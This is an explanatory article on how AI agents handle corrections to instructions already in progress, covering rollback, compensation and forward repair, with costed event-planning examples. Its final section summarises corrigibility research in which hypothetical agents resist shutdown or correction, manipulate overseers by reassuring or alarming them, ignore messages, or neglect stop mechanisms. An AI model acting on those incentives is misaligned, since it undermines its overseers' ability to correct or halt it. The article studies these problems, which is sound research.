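# Correcting a mistaken instruction while an AI agent is carrying it out

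## What it means to correct an instruction already being carried out

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that acts on someone's behalf. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, define it as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, reasons over them with some autonomy and acts toward goals that a user specifies. The agent works in a loop in which it reads the text in front of it, decides on a next step, carries it out through a tool such as a file editor, a browser or a payment service, reads the result, and decides again. A task may run for minutes or hours. The instruction that starts the loop is called a directive. It may come from a person or another agent, and whoever has the right to give it is the agent's principal.

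A correction is a message that changes, withdraws or halts an instruction the agent is already carrying out. People often notice a mistake only after the agent has begun, when the first results reveal a missing condition or a wrong date. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of computer science, have studied a related problem since the 1990s: whether a program with a broken plan should patch it or compute a new one. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) traces that work from Nebel and Koehler, who proved that reusing an old plan is in the worst case no more efficient than planning from scratch, to Fox and colleagues, who found that repair preserves far more of the old plan. In most of that research, the goal stays fixed while the world changes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) addresses the case where the user changes the goal while the agent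 is working.

### Context and world state

If the agent had done nothing but think, a late correction would be no worse than a better first instruction. The difference lies in what it has done meanwhile. Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's situation into two layers. One is its context, the text it works from, which holds its instructions, its past actions and their results. The other is the world state, meaning everything outside the agent that its actions can change: files, bookings, bank balances, what other people believe. Anyone who controls the agent can cut its context back to an earlier point. The world state goes back only in part, and how far depends on the actions taken. (The time and computing already spent are lost in any case, and Zhai and colleagues leave them out of their model.)

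Suppose an agent has emailed a client the wrong price. If that step is deleted from the agent's context, the client still has the email, but the agent has no record of sending it and may well send another. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent unsure of an earlier step's effect inspect the current state before deciding whether to keep, repair or retry the step, because repeating an operation such as sending a message produces an additional effect. In *Voice Agents* (2026), the available corrections depend on whether an operation has been dispatched. The agent can often revise a plan with no outside effects, but an operation already dispatched may need a cancellation, a compensating action or human intervention.

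The word "correction" comes from conversation, where one speaker repairs a sentence and both continue talking. Wang and colleagues point out that this model doesn't fit agents, because the problem is something the agent has done to a user's files, accounts or acquaintances.

### Four kinds of correction

Suppose an agent has been told to arrange an event on the 12th. If its principal then writes "also invite the marketing team", that is an addition, which keeps the existing requirements and introduces a new one. "The 19th, not the 12th" is a revision, which replaces one requirement with another. "We don't need badges after all" is a retraction, which withdraws a requirement and leaves the rest in force. "Do nothing more" is a stop. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, use addition, revision and retraction as the categories of their benchmark for web agents.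 A stop needs its own category because it doesn't specify what the agent should do with half-finished work.

Other researchers classify corrections differently. Zhai and colleagues separate corrections that extend a directive from those that narrow it, for example by setting a budget limit of 5,000. The limit only adds a requirement, but if the agent has already spent 6,000, it conflicts with finished work as much as a revision would. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes conditional corrections, such as allowing overnight flights if daytime flights cost over $150 more. The agent must then check the website to find out which requirement applies. These categories describe what the principal now wants, but they are a poor guide to how much work the agent must undo.

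### Four classes of action

How much a correction can undo depends on the actions the agent has already taken. A read-only action changes nothing outside the agent. The agent can undo a reversible action exactly and offset a compensable one with some loss, but it can do neither with an irreversible one. To offset an action, the agent takes a compensating action, such as a cancellation or a correcting email, which leaves the original event in the record. Zhai and colleagues take the idea of compensation from database research on long transactions, called sagas. They call read-only actions "idempotent", which is a little misleading because the term strictly covers any action that has the same outcome when performed twice, including deleting a file.

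*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full; the agent or its principal must be able to write it back without another person's help; and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of past events can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. The record must also be made before the agent acts, because once an agent has deleted a database, it can't work out from what remains how to restore it. In *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents that share a system, every tool saves what its undo will need before it acts and has a script ready for restoring the old state.

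So the class depends on the action and its circumstances, not on the tool's name. An edit to a private file is reversible while a saved copy exists. But if a colleague has since worked on the same file, restoring the saved copy destroys her work. Waghmare and Sufi count that as a failed recovery, even though the file looks exactly as it did before the agent touched it.

Their own scheme adds a fifth class for recoveries that need a human, an outside process or an unbounded effort, such as regaining access that the agent has given up. In a four-class scheme, such an action is compensable if the principal can find the person who will help, and irreversible if not.

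The schemes disagree about email. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, and *CoAgent* lists external mail among the operations with no reverse. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow it. Both positions are defensible because they describe different effects. Once forty people have read a message, nobody can undo that, but a wrong date does harm only when guests act on it, and a second email can prevent most of that harm. The invitation in the event example below therefore counts as compensable, though an email that leaked a list of salaries would not.

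### Where the error came from

A correction can have three causes. The principal may have made a mistake, such as writing "12th" instead of "19th". The agent may have misread a correct instruction. Or the instruction may have been correct and correctly read, but circumstances then changed, such as when an event's main speaker fell ill, an airline cancelled a flight, or a service the agent planned to use began rejecting its requests.

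A user's misstatement and an agent's misreading are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions of developers working with coding agents and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back. In 26.95% of these episodes, the agent had misinterpreted the request. In 44.10% of those misreadings, the developer had left a consequential gap in the request, and the agent had filled it with something plausible. One agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. Web users step in for similarly mixed reasons, according to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026). The agent may have made a mistake or be repeating itself without progress, the instructions may have been incomplete, or the website may be too awkward for the agent.

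Sometimes the agent has clearly misread the instruction. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which a user asked for an update to a README file (the text that introduces a software project) and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, so the correction contained no new information.

All three cases leave the world in the same state, and guests with the wrong date need the same second email whatever the cause. The cases differ in which of the agent's other results it can still trust. If the principal made a slip, the agent can look for the steps that rest on the mistaken word. If the agent misread the instruction, other steps may rest on the same misunderstanding, and just repeating the instruction may reproduce it. If circumstances changed, the earlier work was right when the agent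 did it, but facts it looked up an hour ago may no longer hold, so it has to check them again.

### Five possible responses

An agent that receives a correction can halt. Halting is the obvious response to an instruction to stop, and a sensible one to any correction the agent does not understand, but it is harmless only in a safe state, meaning one in which the unfinished work causes no harm. An agent that has emailed 20 of 40 guests is not in a safe state. The point at which an agent halts is also not sharply defined, because some actions may already be in preparation or dispatched. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a system that freezes the agent at the boundary of its current step and, once the user has revised the goal, discards any action the model was still preparing under the old goal, but leaves actions already dispatched in place. Tewari also considers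 abandoning the goal and passing the matter to a human, which amounts to halting permanently.

Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent that ignores a correction from one that adds it to the context and continues without undoing anything. Ignoring the correction is hardly ever right, but adding it and continuing is right when no finished work conflicts with it, such as when the user adds a guest before the invitations have gone out.

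The agent can restart from scratch, undoing or compensating for everything it has done and beginning again with the corrected instruction. This is simple, but it discards good work along with bad. It also doesn't restore the starting point, because compensated and irreversible actions leave traces that remain during the second attempt. Zhang and colleagues found that web agents did worse when a revision came with a browser reset, and better when they received a rewritten instruction and kept the browser as it was.

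The remaining two responses keep part of the work. Rollback means returning to an earlier point by undoing or compensating for the actions taken since. In Zhai and colleagues' version, the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the corrected directive, goes back to just before it, and replans from there. Repairing forward means leaving earlier actions in place and adding whatever actions are needed to satisfy the new directive. With a strict rollback, guests receive a cancellation and later a new invitation, while with a forward repair they receive one message with the new date.

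For forward repair, the agent must know what to change and what to preserve. Yang and colleagues give the example of a project briefing that moves by one day, where the calendar entry and the team announcement must change but a settled flight booking must not. Their system therefore stores the values the user wants, the facts the agent must preserve, and what the applications currently display.

### An event on the wrong date

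Zhai and colleagues test their theory partly on a 15-step event-planning task, which moves from searches through drafts to bookings, invitations and payments. A shorter version shows how the classes and responses fit together. In it, the agent is working from the wrong date for the event, the 12th instead of the 19th.

| Step | Class | Depends on the date? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the guest list | Read-only | No |
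| 2. Drafts an invitation bearing the date | Reversible | Yes |
| 3. Orders undated badges, cancellable for 100 | Compensable | No |
| 4. Books a room, cancellable for 50 | Compensable | Yes |
| 5. Emails the invitation to 40 guests | Compensable | Yes |
| 6. Pays a non-refundable deposit of 200 | Irreversible | Yes |

If the correction arrives when the agent has only read the guest list, it has the same effect as a better first instruction. Nothing outside the agent has changed, and the list is as useful for the 19th as for the 12th, so the agent can continue with the new date. Halting would also be safe, and restarting would waste only the work of reading the list.

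Once the emails are out, the same correction calls for judgement. The agent can change the date on the draft. The badge order can stand because the badges have no date on them, and an agent that restarted from scratch would pay to cancel an order it still needs. The room is booked for the wrong day, and forty people have the 12th in their diaries. Some may have bought train tickets, and others may have declined although they are free on the 19th. Halting is now the dangerous choice, because guests go on making arrangements while the agent does nothing. Repairing forward looks best, provided the agent secures a room for the 19th before it writes to anyone. Otherwise it may have to send a third email if no room is available that day. Another agent may already have ordered food for the 12th. For that agent, the message would be a stale correction, one that arrives after the recipient has acted.

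After the deposit, everything in the previous paragraph still applies, and the agent has also spent 200. The payee might agree to transfer the money to the 19th, but the agent cannot make that happen alone. An event on the 19th is still possible, but money has already gone toward the 12th, and a principal who learns this may prefer to keep the old date. The agent therefore has good reason to report what it has done and what it cannot undo before doing anything else.

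### What theory, experiments and records can establish

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the corrected instruction, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is secure, but it doesn't show how often real agents end up in that position. Their rule for choosing the rollback point needs stronger assumptions, among them that only compensable and irreversible actions determine whether earlier work still fits the corrected instruction. That assumption can fail, since a draft invitation with the old date is reversible but no longer fits.

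In controlled experiments, researchers can give the same correction to agents that respond in different ways and attribute differences in outcome to the response. The weakness of these experiments is that the agents' actions have few real consequences. Zhai and colleagues used simulated tools. Zou and colleagues used interruptions that supply missing information and never invalidate completed work, so their results provide evidence about whether an agent takes up a correction, but hardly any about whether it can undo the effects of its earlier actions. Zhang and colleagues tested recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on web navigation and information gathering, where there is little to undo. Waghmare and Sufi did change and restore real files and databases, but they used synthetic contents on local machines, without simultaneous edits by others.

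Observing deployed systems shows how often different outcomes occur, which theory and experiments do not. Tang and colleagues report that in 90.50% of their episodes, developers wasted effort and lost trust in the agent, but no system was irreversibly damaged. This is the best available sign that most corrections concern recoverable work, at least in programming. However, a language model assigned the severity labels, and it agreed with human experts on only 64% of a test sample. The logs also contain only visible pushback, so they omit cases where a developer silently fixed the agent's work.

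Accident records and investigations start with cases where something went wrong. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 publicly reported cases of harm or controversy from two public repositories. Such cases show that a given failure can happen outside a laboratory. They do not show how often it happens, because nobody counts the runs without incident. The reports also seldom document consistently whether the agent needed approval for its actions, whether it was running in the background, or how much it could change. A full investigation can fill in those details for a single accident.

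## Theory of what a late correction costs

The theory of undoing half-finished work comes from databases. A transaction is a group of database operations that must either all take effect or have no effect. The database usually protects a transaction by locking every record it uses until it ends. Locks do little harm if the transaction takes a fraction of a second, but if it takes hours, everyone else who needs those records has to wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long job, which they called a saga, into smaller transactions that each release their records when they finish.

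A failure can now leave the job half done, so Garcia-Molina and Salem pair each step with a compensating action. If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ and the compensations C₁ to Cₙ₋₁, the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁ (for some j from 0 to n − 1)

Either the whole job succeeds, or the system compensates for the steps that succeeded, starting with the latest. The last step needs no compensation because the job is finished once that step succeeds.

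Compensation seldom restores the old data. If a step reserves a seat on a flight, Garcia-Molina and Salem explain, its compensation can subtract one from the number of reservations but can't write back the earlier number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a later database paper, describes the purpose of compensation as leaving intact the work of anyone who has already relied on the faulty step. Compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the earlier one.

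Some actions are harder to offset. The sender of a letter can write again to explain the problem, and a company that has printed a cheque can tell its bank to stop payment, but Garcia-Molina and Salem concede that it may be impossible to undo the firing of a missile. A compensation can also fail because of a bug or a missing file, and the system can then neither undo the job nor finish it. For such failures, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version of the compensation or, less elegantly, asking a programmer to fix the one that failed.

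The system can also store a save-point, a copy of the program's state between two steps. After a failure, it compensates only for the steps since the save-point and runs forward again from there. The system is still doing the same job after this kind of recovery, whereas a correction changes the job. Some of the finished work may serve the new goal as well as it served the old one, so the agent has to decide how much to keep.

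### A formula for the cost

Zhai and colleagues treat what the agent has done as a list of n steps. When a correction arrives, the agent chooses a step k up to which it keeps its context, a set of compensating actions for the steps after k, and a plan for continuing. The adaptation cost of that choice is:

adaptation cost = cost of the compensating actions + cost of the work abandoned after step k

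The formula works with any additive unit, such as money or minutes. It omits the cost of the new plan and any harm that the compensation does not repair. An agent that ignores the correction has an adaptation cost of zero, so the formula is useful only for comparing choices that satisfy the corrected directive.

Zhai and colleagues' central proposition gives the cost of a past action that conflicts with the corrected directive. A read-only action costs nothing because it leaves nothing to undo. A reversible action costs as much as its inverse, which is usually little. A compensable action has a positive cost that no algorithm can avoid once the agent has acted. If the action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the corrected directive. A better planner or a more capable model would not change this, because the cost comes from what the agent has already done.

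The proposition is a little less strict than it looks. Zhai and colleagues write that compensation has a nonzero cost by definition, but their definition of a compensable action doesn't include cost, so this is an extra assumption. It is usually reasonable, though a hotel booking with free cancellation is nearly an exception. They also class an action as irreversible if compensation is possible but prohibitively costly, so "impossible" in that case only means "too costly".

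The result also depends on what counts as a conflict. The lost deposit for the 12th doesn't conflict with an event on the 19th unless the directive also limits spending. In Zhai and colleagues' system, a language model decides whether something conflicts.

### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

An agent can add avoidable costs to the unavoidable ones by going back too far. Zhai and colleagues' rule sends it back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the corrected directive. If that action is step i, the agent keeps steps 1 to i − 1. They prove that no other rollback point is cheaper, given three assumptions:

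- Separability: the steps up to any point fit the corrected directive if and only if every compensable and irreversible action among them does.
- Monotone compensation: going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Monotone waste: going back further never reduces the cost of abandoned work.

The proof first uses separability to show that the agent cannot keep step i, so the last step it keeps must be from 0 to i − 1. By monotonicity, neither part of the cost can fall as the agent goes back further, so no earlier point has a lower cost than i − 1.

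Zhai and colleagues also claim that i − 1 is the only cheapest point, which doesn't follow. If the step before the conflict was a search that took no measurable effort, going back past it costs the same. The error matters little, because the rule still finds a cheapest point, and that point is the only one if every abandoned step costs something. They acknowledge that monotone compensation could fail if a supplier gave a discount for cancelling several things together, but they saw no such case in their benchmark.

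The algorithm follows the rule closely. A language model judges the compensable and irreversible actions one by one until it finds a conflict. The agent then goes through steps i to n, applying the inverse of each reversible action, compensating for each compensable one, and calling a fallback routine for each irreversible one. Finally, it cuts its context back to step i − 1 and replans from that context, the corrected directive and the current state of the world.

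### The event example in numbers

In the event example, the emails with the wrong date have gone out by the end of step 5, and cancelling the badges would cost 100 and cancelling the room 50. To put everything in the same unit, suppose that a message to all the guests counts as 40, or 1 for each reader's attention, and that each step the agent must repeat counts as 10. After step 6, the agent has also lost a deposit of 200, which counts here as abandoned work.

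| Response | After step 5, by the formula | After step 5, with omitted costs | After step 6, by the formula | After step 6, with omitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | Goal unmet | 0 | Goal unmet |
| Add the correction and continue | 0 | Goal unmet | 0 | Goal unmet |
| Restart from scratch | 240 | 280 | 450 | 490 |
| Roll back to before step 4 | 110 | 160 | 320 | 370 |
| Repair forward | 110 | 110 | 320 | 320 |

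An agent that restarts after step 5 incurs 190 in compensation (100 for the badges, 50 for the room and 40 for a cancellation message) and 50 for redoing five steps. Under the earliest-conflict rule, it goes back to just before the room booking, so it keeps the badges, incurs 90 in compensation and redoes two steps. An agent that repairs forward also incurs 90 and redoes two steps, the draft and the room booking. It doesn't need to resend the invitation because its correcting message gives the new date.

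Rollback and forward repair cost the same under the formula, but the formula omits what has to be done after a rollback. Sending the new invitation costs another 40 and correcting the draft costs 10, so forward repair costs 50 less in total. Most of that difference is the cost assigned to the guests' attention. If messages cost nothing, the difference would be only 10.

The deposit adds 210 to the cost of every response that reaches the 19th: 200 for the lost money and 10 for making the payment again. The same response is still the cheapest of these, but the change may no longer be worth making. With forward repair, the 19th has to be worth at least 110 more than the 12th if the correction arrives after step 5, and at least 320 more if it arrives after step 6.

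### Where the rule goes wrong

The draft invitation breaks the separability assumption. Unless the planner notices the old date in the draft, 40 guests will receive that date a second time. Zhai and colleagues' algorithm calls a language model to check only compensable and irreversible actions, so the model never checks the draft. Their reply that the model can take such cases into account therefore doesn't apply here. A better defence is that the planner may spot the old date while it works out the next steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

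One fix is to check reversible actions as well. In the event example, this moves the rollback point from before step 4 to before step 2, so the agent also cancels the correct badges. The cost under the formula rises from 110 to 230, which is almost the cost of a restart.

The problem arises because the agent discards everything after a single point. Even under the original rule, the cost depends on the order of unrelated steps. If the agent had booked the room before ordering the badges, it would have to cancel both, and the cost would be 220 instead of 110. The theorem holds for this kind of rollback, but it doesn't cover an agent that keeps valid work from both before and after a mistake. Zhai and colleagues found that the rule wasted far fewer steps than a restart at similar quality on StreamBench, their own benchmark, but they didn't test it against a selective method.

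In *REVISE*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism and instead propose a system that records which data each step reads and which steps depend on which others. When a correction changes the budget, for example, the system finds every step that read the budget and every later step that relied on those. It stops or reruns these steps and keeps the others. Before it releases a step's result, it checks that no newer correction has changed anything that step used.

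Qi and colleagues compared this method with rollback to the earliest conflict, giving both the same dependency records. On workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for language-model applications, selective recovery needed 43.6% fewer model calls. In replays of real coding tasks, it reduced recomputation by 12.94% but barely changed how long each task took. The system held back outside effects until its final check, so these figures measure only saved computation, not outside consequences such as cancellation fees or confusion among guests.

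Qi and colleagues also examined 30 moments in real coding sessions when a user's message was waiting while the agent worked. They judged 20 of the messages to be revisions. For ten of these, the simple rule of discarding everything after one point was broadly suitable. For six, some later work looked independent of the change. They chose the sample to develop categories, not to estimate frequencies, but it suggests that the simple rule is often good enough for programming, where much of the work depends on earlier steps.

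Selective repair depends on the quality of the dependency records. When Qi and colleagues removed the detailed records in 48 test cases, their system fell back on the equivalent of a full restart, which is safe but saves nothing. In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) built dependency graphs from what agents had actually read and tested them on 60 workflows, each run twice. With GPT-6.1 Sol, repair from the graph and repair with the full context both produced a correct complete plan every time, and using the graph saved an estimated 4.0%. With GPT-6 Luna, repair from the graph succeeded in 84.8% of cases, compared with 99.6% for repair with the full context.

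One reason, according to Retinraj, is that such a graph can leave out alternatives the agent never looked at. An agent that booked the cheapest room for the 12th may never have seen the cheapest one for the 19th. The record of what it read is accurate, but it isn't enough to remake the decision.

A more cautious method exists in databases. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, describes Delete and Rederive, an algorithm that deletes everything a change might affect and then restores whatever still has support. This suits computed results, which are easy to produce again, better than room bookings, because an agent that cancels a booking unnecessarily pays a cancellation fee and may not get the room back. *CoAgent* also uses selective repair, but for several agents that share a system.

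### Slips in the algorithm and the bound

Zhai and colleagues' printed algorithm compensates for the earliest discarded step first, whereas a saga starts with the latest. Suppose one step raises a ticket price from 10 to 12 and another raises it from 12 to 15. Undoing each step means writing back the price from just before it. If the agent undoes the latest step first, it writes 12 and then 10, which restores the original price. If it undoes the earliest step first, it writes 10 and then 12, which leaves the price at 12 instead of 10.

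The definition of an inverse guarantees only that doing an action and then immediately undoing it changes nothing. If an agent does action a and then action b, the definition guarantees a clean undo only if the agent reverses b before a. Reversing a first also works if the two actions don't affect each other. SagaLLM, an earlier system that applies sagas to language-model agents, runs compensations in reverse order, according to *POLAR* (2026). The only change Zhai and colleagues' algorithm needs is to do the same. Their theorem is unaffected because it concerns where to roll back to.

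Zhai and colleagues also try to estimate, before a task begins, how hard it will be to correct. They define the reversibility ratio ρ as the share of available tools that are read-only or reversible, and claim that a run of n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. An agent with one tool each for reading, editing, emailing and paying has a ratio of 0.5, so ten actions should include at least five of this kind. But if the agent reads eight times, edits once and sends one email, only the email counts. The bound holds only if the agent uses all its tools equally often or favours the irreversible ones.

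Even then, the bound includes actions that a correction may not affect. In the event example, the agent uses six tools once each, and two of them are read-only or reversible, so the bound is four. One of the four compensable or irreversible actions is the badge order, which the new date doesn't affect.

The loose use of "idempotent" to mean read-only causes trouble here too. An engineer who classified tools by Zhai and colleagues' formal condition alone would treat "set the event date to the 12th" as an action that never needs undoing. Microsoft's guidance on sagas uses "idempotent" for steps that a system can safely retry to complete a job after the point of no return, and those steps do change things. The proposition's zero cost applies only to read-only actions, and even a search for rooms on the 12th has to be repeated if the date is corrected to the 19th.

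### Leaving irreversible actions until last

None of these faults weakens the limit set by irreversible actions. *DART* (2026) describes a system that accounts for that limit when recovering from failures. Before restoring a checkpoint, the system checks that doing so wouldn't undermine later work that has already used the result or cross a prohibited irreversible effect. If no checkpoint passes, the system does not roll back locally.

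Since the planner cannot remove the cost, Zhai and colleagues recommend changing the tools and the order of work. Suppliers can offer ways to cancel, designers can make actions reversible by default, and agents can postpone irreversible steps. Postponing helps even if the tools stay the same. Suppose the agent could pay the deposit at any of the six steps, and a correction is equally likely to arrive after each one. If the agent pays first, it loses the deposit whenever a correction arrives. If it pays last, it loses the deposit in only one case in six, and the expected loss falls from 200 to about 33.

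The same arithmetic implies that an agent should do steps that are easy to undo before steps that are hard to undo, provided the steps don't depend on one another and are equally likely to be wrong. Engineers already follow part of this advice. In its *compensating transaction* guidance, Microsoft advises designers to identify the points of no return and to place irreversible steps after all critical checks have succeeded.

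Software can also enforce the delay. *Atomix* (2026) describes a layer between agents and their tools that holds irreversible effects, such as outgoing messages, until the system commits the work. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid messages, it released all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. *Cordon* (2026) proposes a similar boundary around a whole task, so that the system can examine the combined result before anything irreversible happens. While the system holds an email, a correction takes no more effort than it would have before the agent wrote it. But an invitation with an unnoticed wrong date looks like any valid message, so the delay helps only if the principal sees the error before the system commits.

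Postponing a step can also cause problems. A venue may not hold a room without a deposit, and a free cancellation period may expire while the agent waits, making the booking more expensive to undo. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* notes that the world can also change between a check and the action that relies on it. If the agent emails the guests first and pays the deposit last, it may find that someone else has taken the room and have to write to all 40 guests again.

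## Theory of whether an agent gains by resisting or inviting correction

The costs in the previous section are for an agent that accepts a correction when it arrives. An agent that can foresee a correction may also be able to prevent it or bring it about. Whether it gains by doing so depends on what its designers set it to maximise. Most of the theory concerns the simplest correction, pressing a button to stop the agent. The results hold for agents that maximise an expected score, and only experiments can show how closely language models match this behaviour.

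### Fixed goals and paid corrections

Suppose an agent's score depends only on whether an event takes place on the 12th. If its principal changes the goal to the 19th, the agent will stop working towards the 12th, which is a loss by its current scoring. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, for example by leaving the principal's messages unread. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form of this argument. The incentive remains even if the agent knows that its designers meant to give it a different goal, because its score depends on the goal they specified.

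An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for accepting the correction. Soares and colleagues examine this in a model where the agent acts, someone either presses a shutdown button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its normal score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward c for shutting down if someone does. They prove that if c is too low, the agent will give up some of its score to make a press less likely, and if c is too high, it will do the same to make a press more likely.

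The safe range can be very narrow. Suppose the normal score is 100 and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. The agent can reassure its principal, which lowers the chance to 10%, or behave alarmingly, which raises it to 90%. Either action lowers the normal score by 1, but this matters only if nobody presses the button.

| Action | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5c = 50 + 0.5c |
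| Reassure the principal | 0.9 × 99 + 0.1c = 89.1 + 0.1c |
| Alarm the principal | 0.1 × 99 + 0.9c = 9.9 + 0.9c |

The agent gains by reassuring people if the compensation c is below 97.75, and by alarming them if c is above 100.25. It leaves the button alone only between those values, and the range shrinks as interference gets easier. Setting c too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low. People press a stop button when something goes wrong, so an agent that gains from being stopped could do harm on purpose to make them press it.

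Soares and colleagues argue that if designers penalized deception or blocking the button, the agent would still gain by finding a method that the penalties don't cover. They would rather build an agent that has no such incentive.

### Utility indifference

Another problem with a fixed reward is that the agent's prospects change as it works. If the agent wins a lottery, its normal score rises, and a reward that was exactly right becomes too low. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that designers calculate the compensation from the difference between what the agent can expect with and without the correction. The LessWrong article *Utility indifference* describes this as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, though not a successful one.

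In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U_N is the normal score, U_S is a score for shutting down properly, and a is the agent's first action. The agent maximises a combined score U:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if someone does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E[U_N | no press, a] is the normal score that the agent expects if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. The second part of f(a) cancels what the agent expects to score for shutting down, and the first part replaces it with what it would have expected without the press. After a press, its expected score is therefore:

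E[U_S | press, a] + f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a]

This equals its expected score without a press. If p is the probability of a press, then:

E[U | a] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press, a] + p × E[U_N | no press, a] = E[U_N | no press, a]

Since p has dropped out, the agent gains nothing by changing p alone. In the example above, neither reassurance nor alarm now gains the agent enough to offset the 1 unit of utility it loses. The agent also shuts down properly after a press. The compensation f(a) depends only on its first action, so by then the agent can no longer change it and does best by maximising U_S.

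### Failures of indifference

An indifferent agent has no incentive to keep the correction channel working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the control software for heavy construction machinery, where making the machines obey a stop order takes a little extra work. Suppose that skipping this work raises the agent's normal score from 100 to 101 but lowers its shutdown score from 0 to −1,000, because the machines would keep running. If the agent does the work, the compensation f is 100 and its score after a press is 100. If it skips the work, f is 1,101 and its score after a press is 101. The agent skips the work because the compensation covers the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however great the damage. For the same reason, an agent that hands tasks to other agents has no incentive to make sure they obey a stop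 order.

The problem extends to everyday decisions, because an indifferent agent behaves as if no correction could arrive until one does. Suppose it can book a non-refundable room for 300 or a room with free cancellation for 310, and there is a 20% chance that the date will change. Paying the extra 10 would avoid an expected loss of 60, but the indifferent agent books the non-refundable room because it is cheaper.

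Indifference can also give the agent a reason to have itself corrected. In another of Soares and colleagues' examples, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. But it could first build a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal score without a press is 10, and the agent receives that amount as compensation when the button is pressed. It builds the device because it then scores 10 whichever way the coin lands. Similarly, an indifferent agent might arrange to be stopped whenever a project goes badly.

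The proof above doesn't rule this out, because the device changes which outcomes come with a press as well as how likely a press is. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expected scores might solve this problem. They consider the neglect of the correction channel harder to fix because it follows from the compensation itself.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent may also learn to resist correction from experience. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to prefer the actions that earn the most. If an operator keeps interrupting a rewarding sequence, the program may learn to avoid the interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely interruptible agents*, define the property a learning program needs to prevent this.

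In their model, an interruption makes the agent follow a substitute policy, such as braking, with probability θ. This probability starts below 1 so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1 so that it eventually obeys. The agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns a policy that would be optimal if they stopped.

Whether a program has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both store an estimate Q of the total future reward for each action in each state. After each step, they move that estimate towards a target:

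Q-learning target = reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

Sarsa target = reward + γ × (Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a short corridor for a reward of 10 or by a longer route for 8. Half the time, an operator interrupts it in the corridor and makes it turn back, for a reward of 0. The operator never interrupts it on the longer route. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones (a discount factor γ of 1), Q-learning values entering the corridor at 10, because the best action there is still to go on. Sarsa values it at 5, because it averages over what the robot actually did, so the robot learns to take the longer route.

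Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it is modified slightly to calculate its target from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

A safely interruptible robot still keeps entering the corridor where it gets interrupted. The operator wants this if the interruptions are a temporary precaution. If the robot should not use the corridor at all, the operator also has to change the rewards, because the robot does not learn from the interruptions to stay out.

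### Several learners

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this guarantee doesn't carry over to a group, even if each agent uses an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own. In their example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a narrow road. Both cars earn rewards for arriving quickly and lose some for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close that he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to stay close. Adam can still brake in principle, but he becomes too afraid to do so, even when there is snow on the road.

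The definition for one learner refers to an optimal policy. In a group, however, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and the group may never settle on stable policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by two other conditions. The agents must keep trying every action in every state, and what an agent learns from a given action in a given state must not depend on θ.

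Agents that observe everyone's actions can satisfy both conditions with an update rule such as Q-learning's. Bob's car would then store separate values for following closely while Adam brakes and following closely while Adam drives on. Adam's interruptions would affect how often each combination occurs, but not what the car learns from each occurrence.

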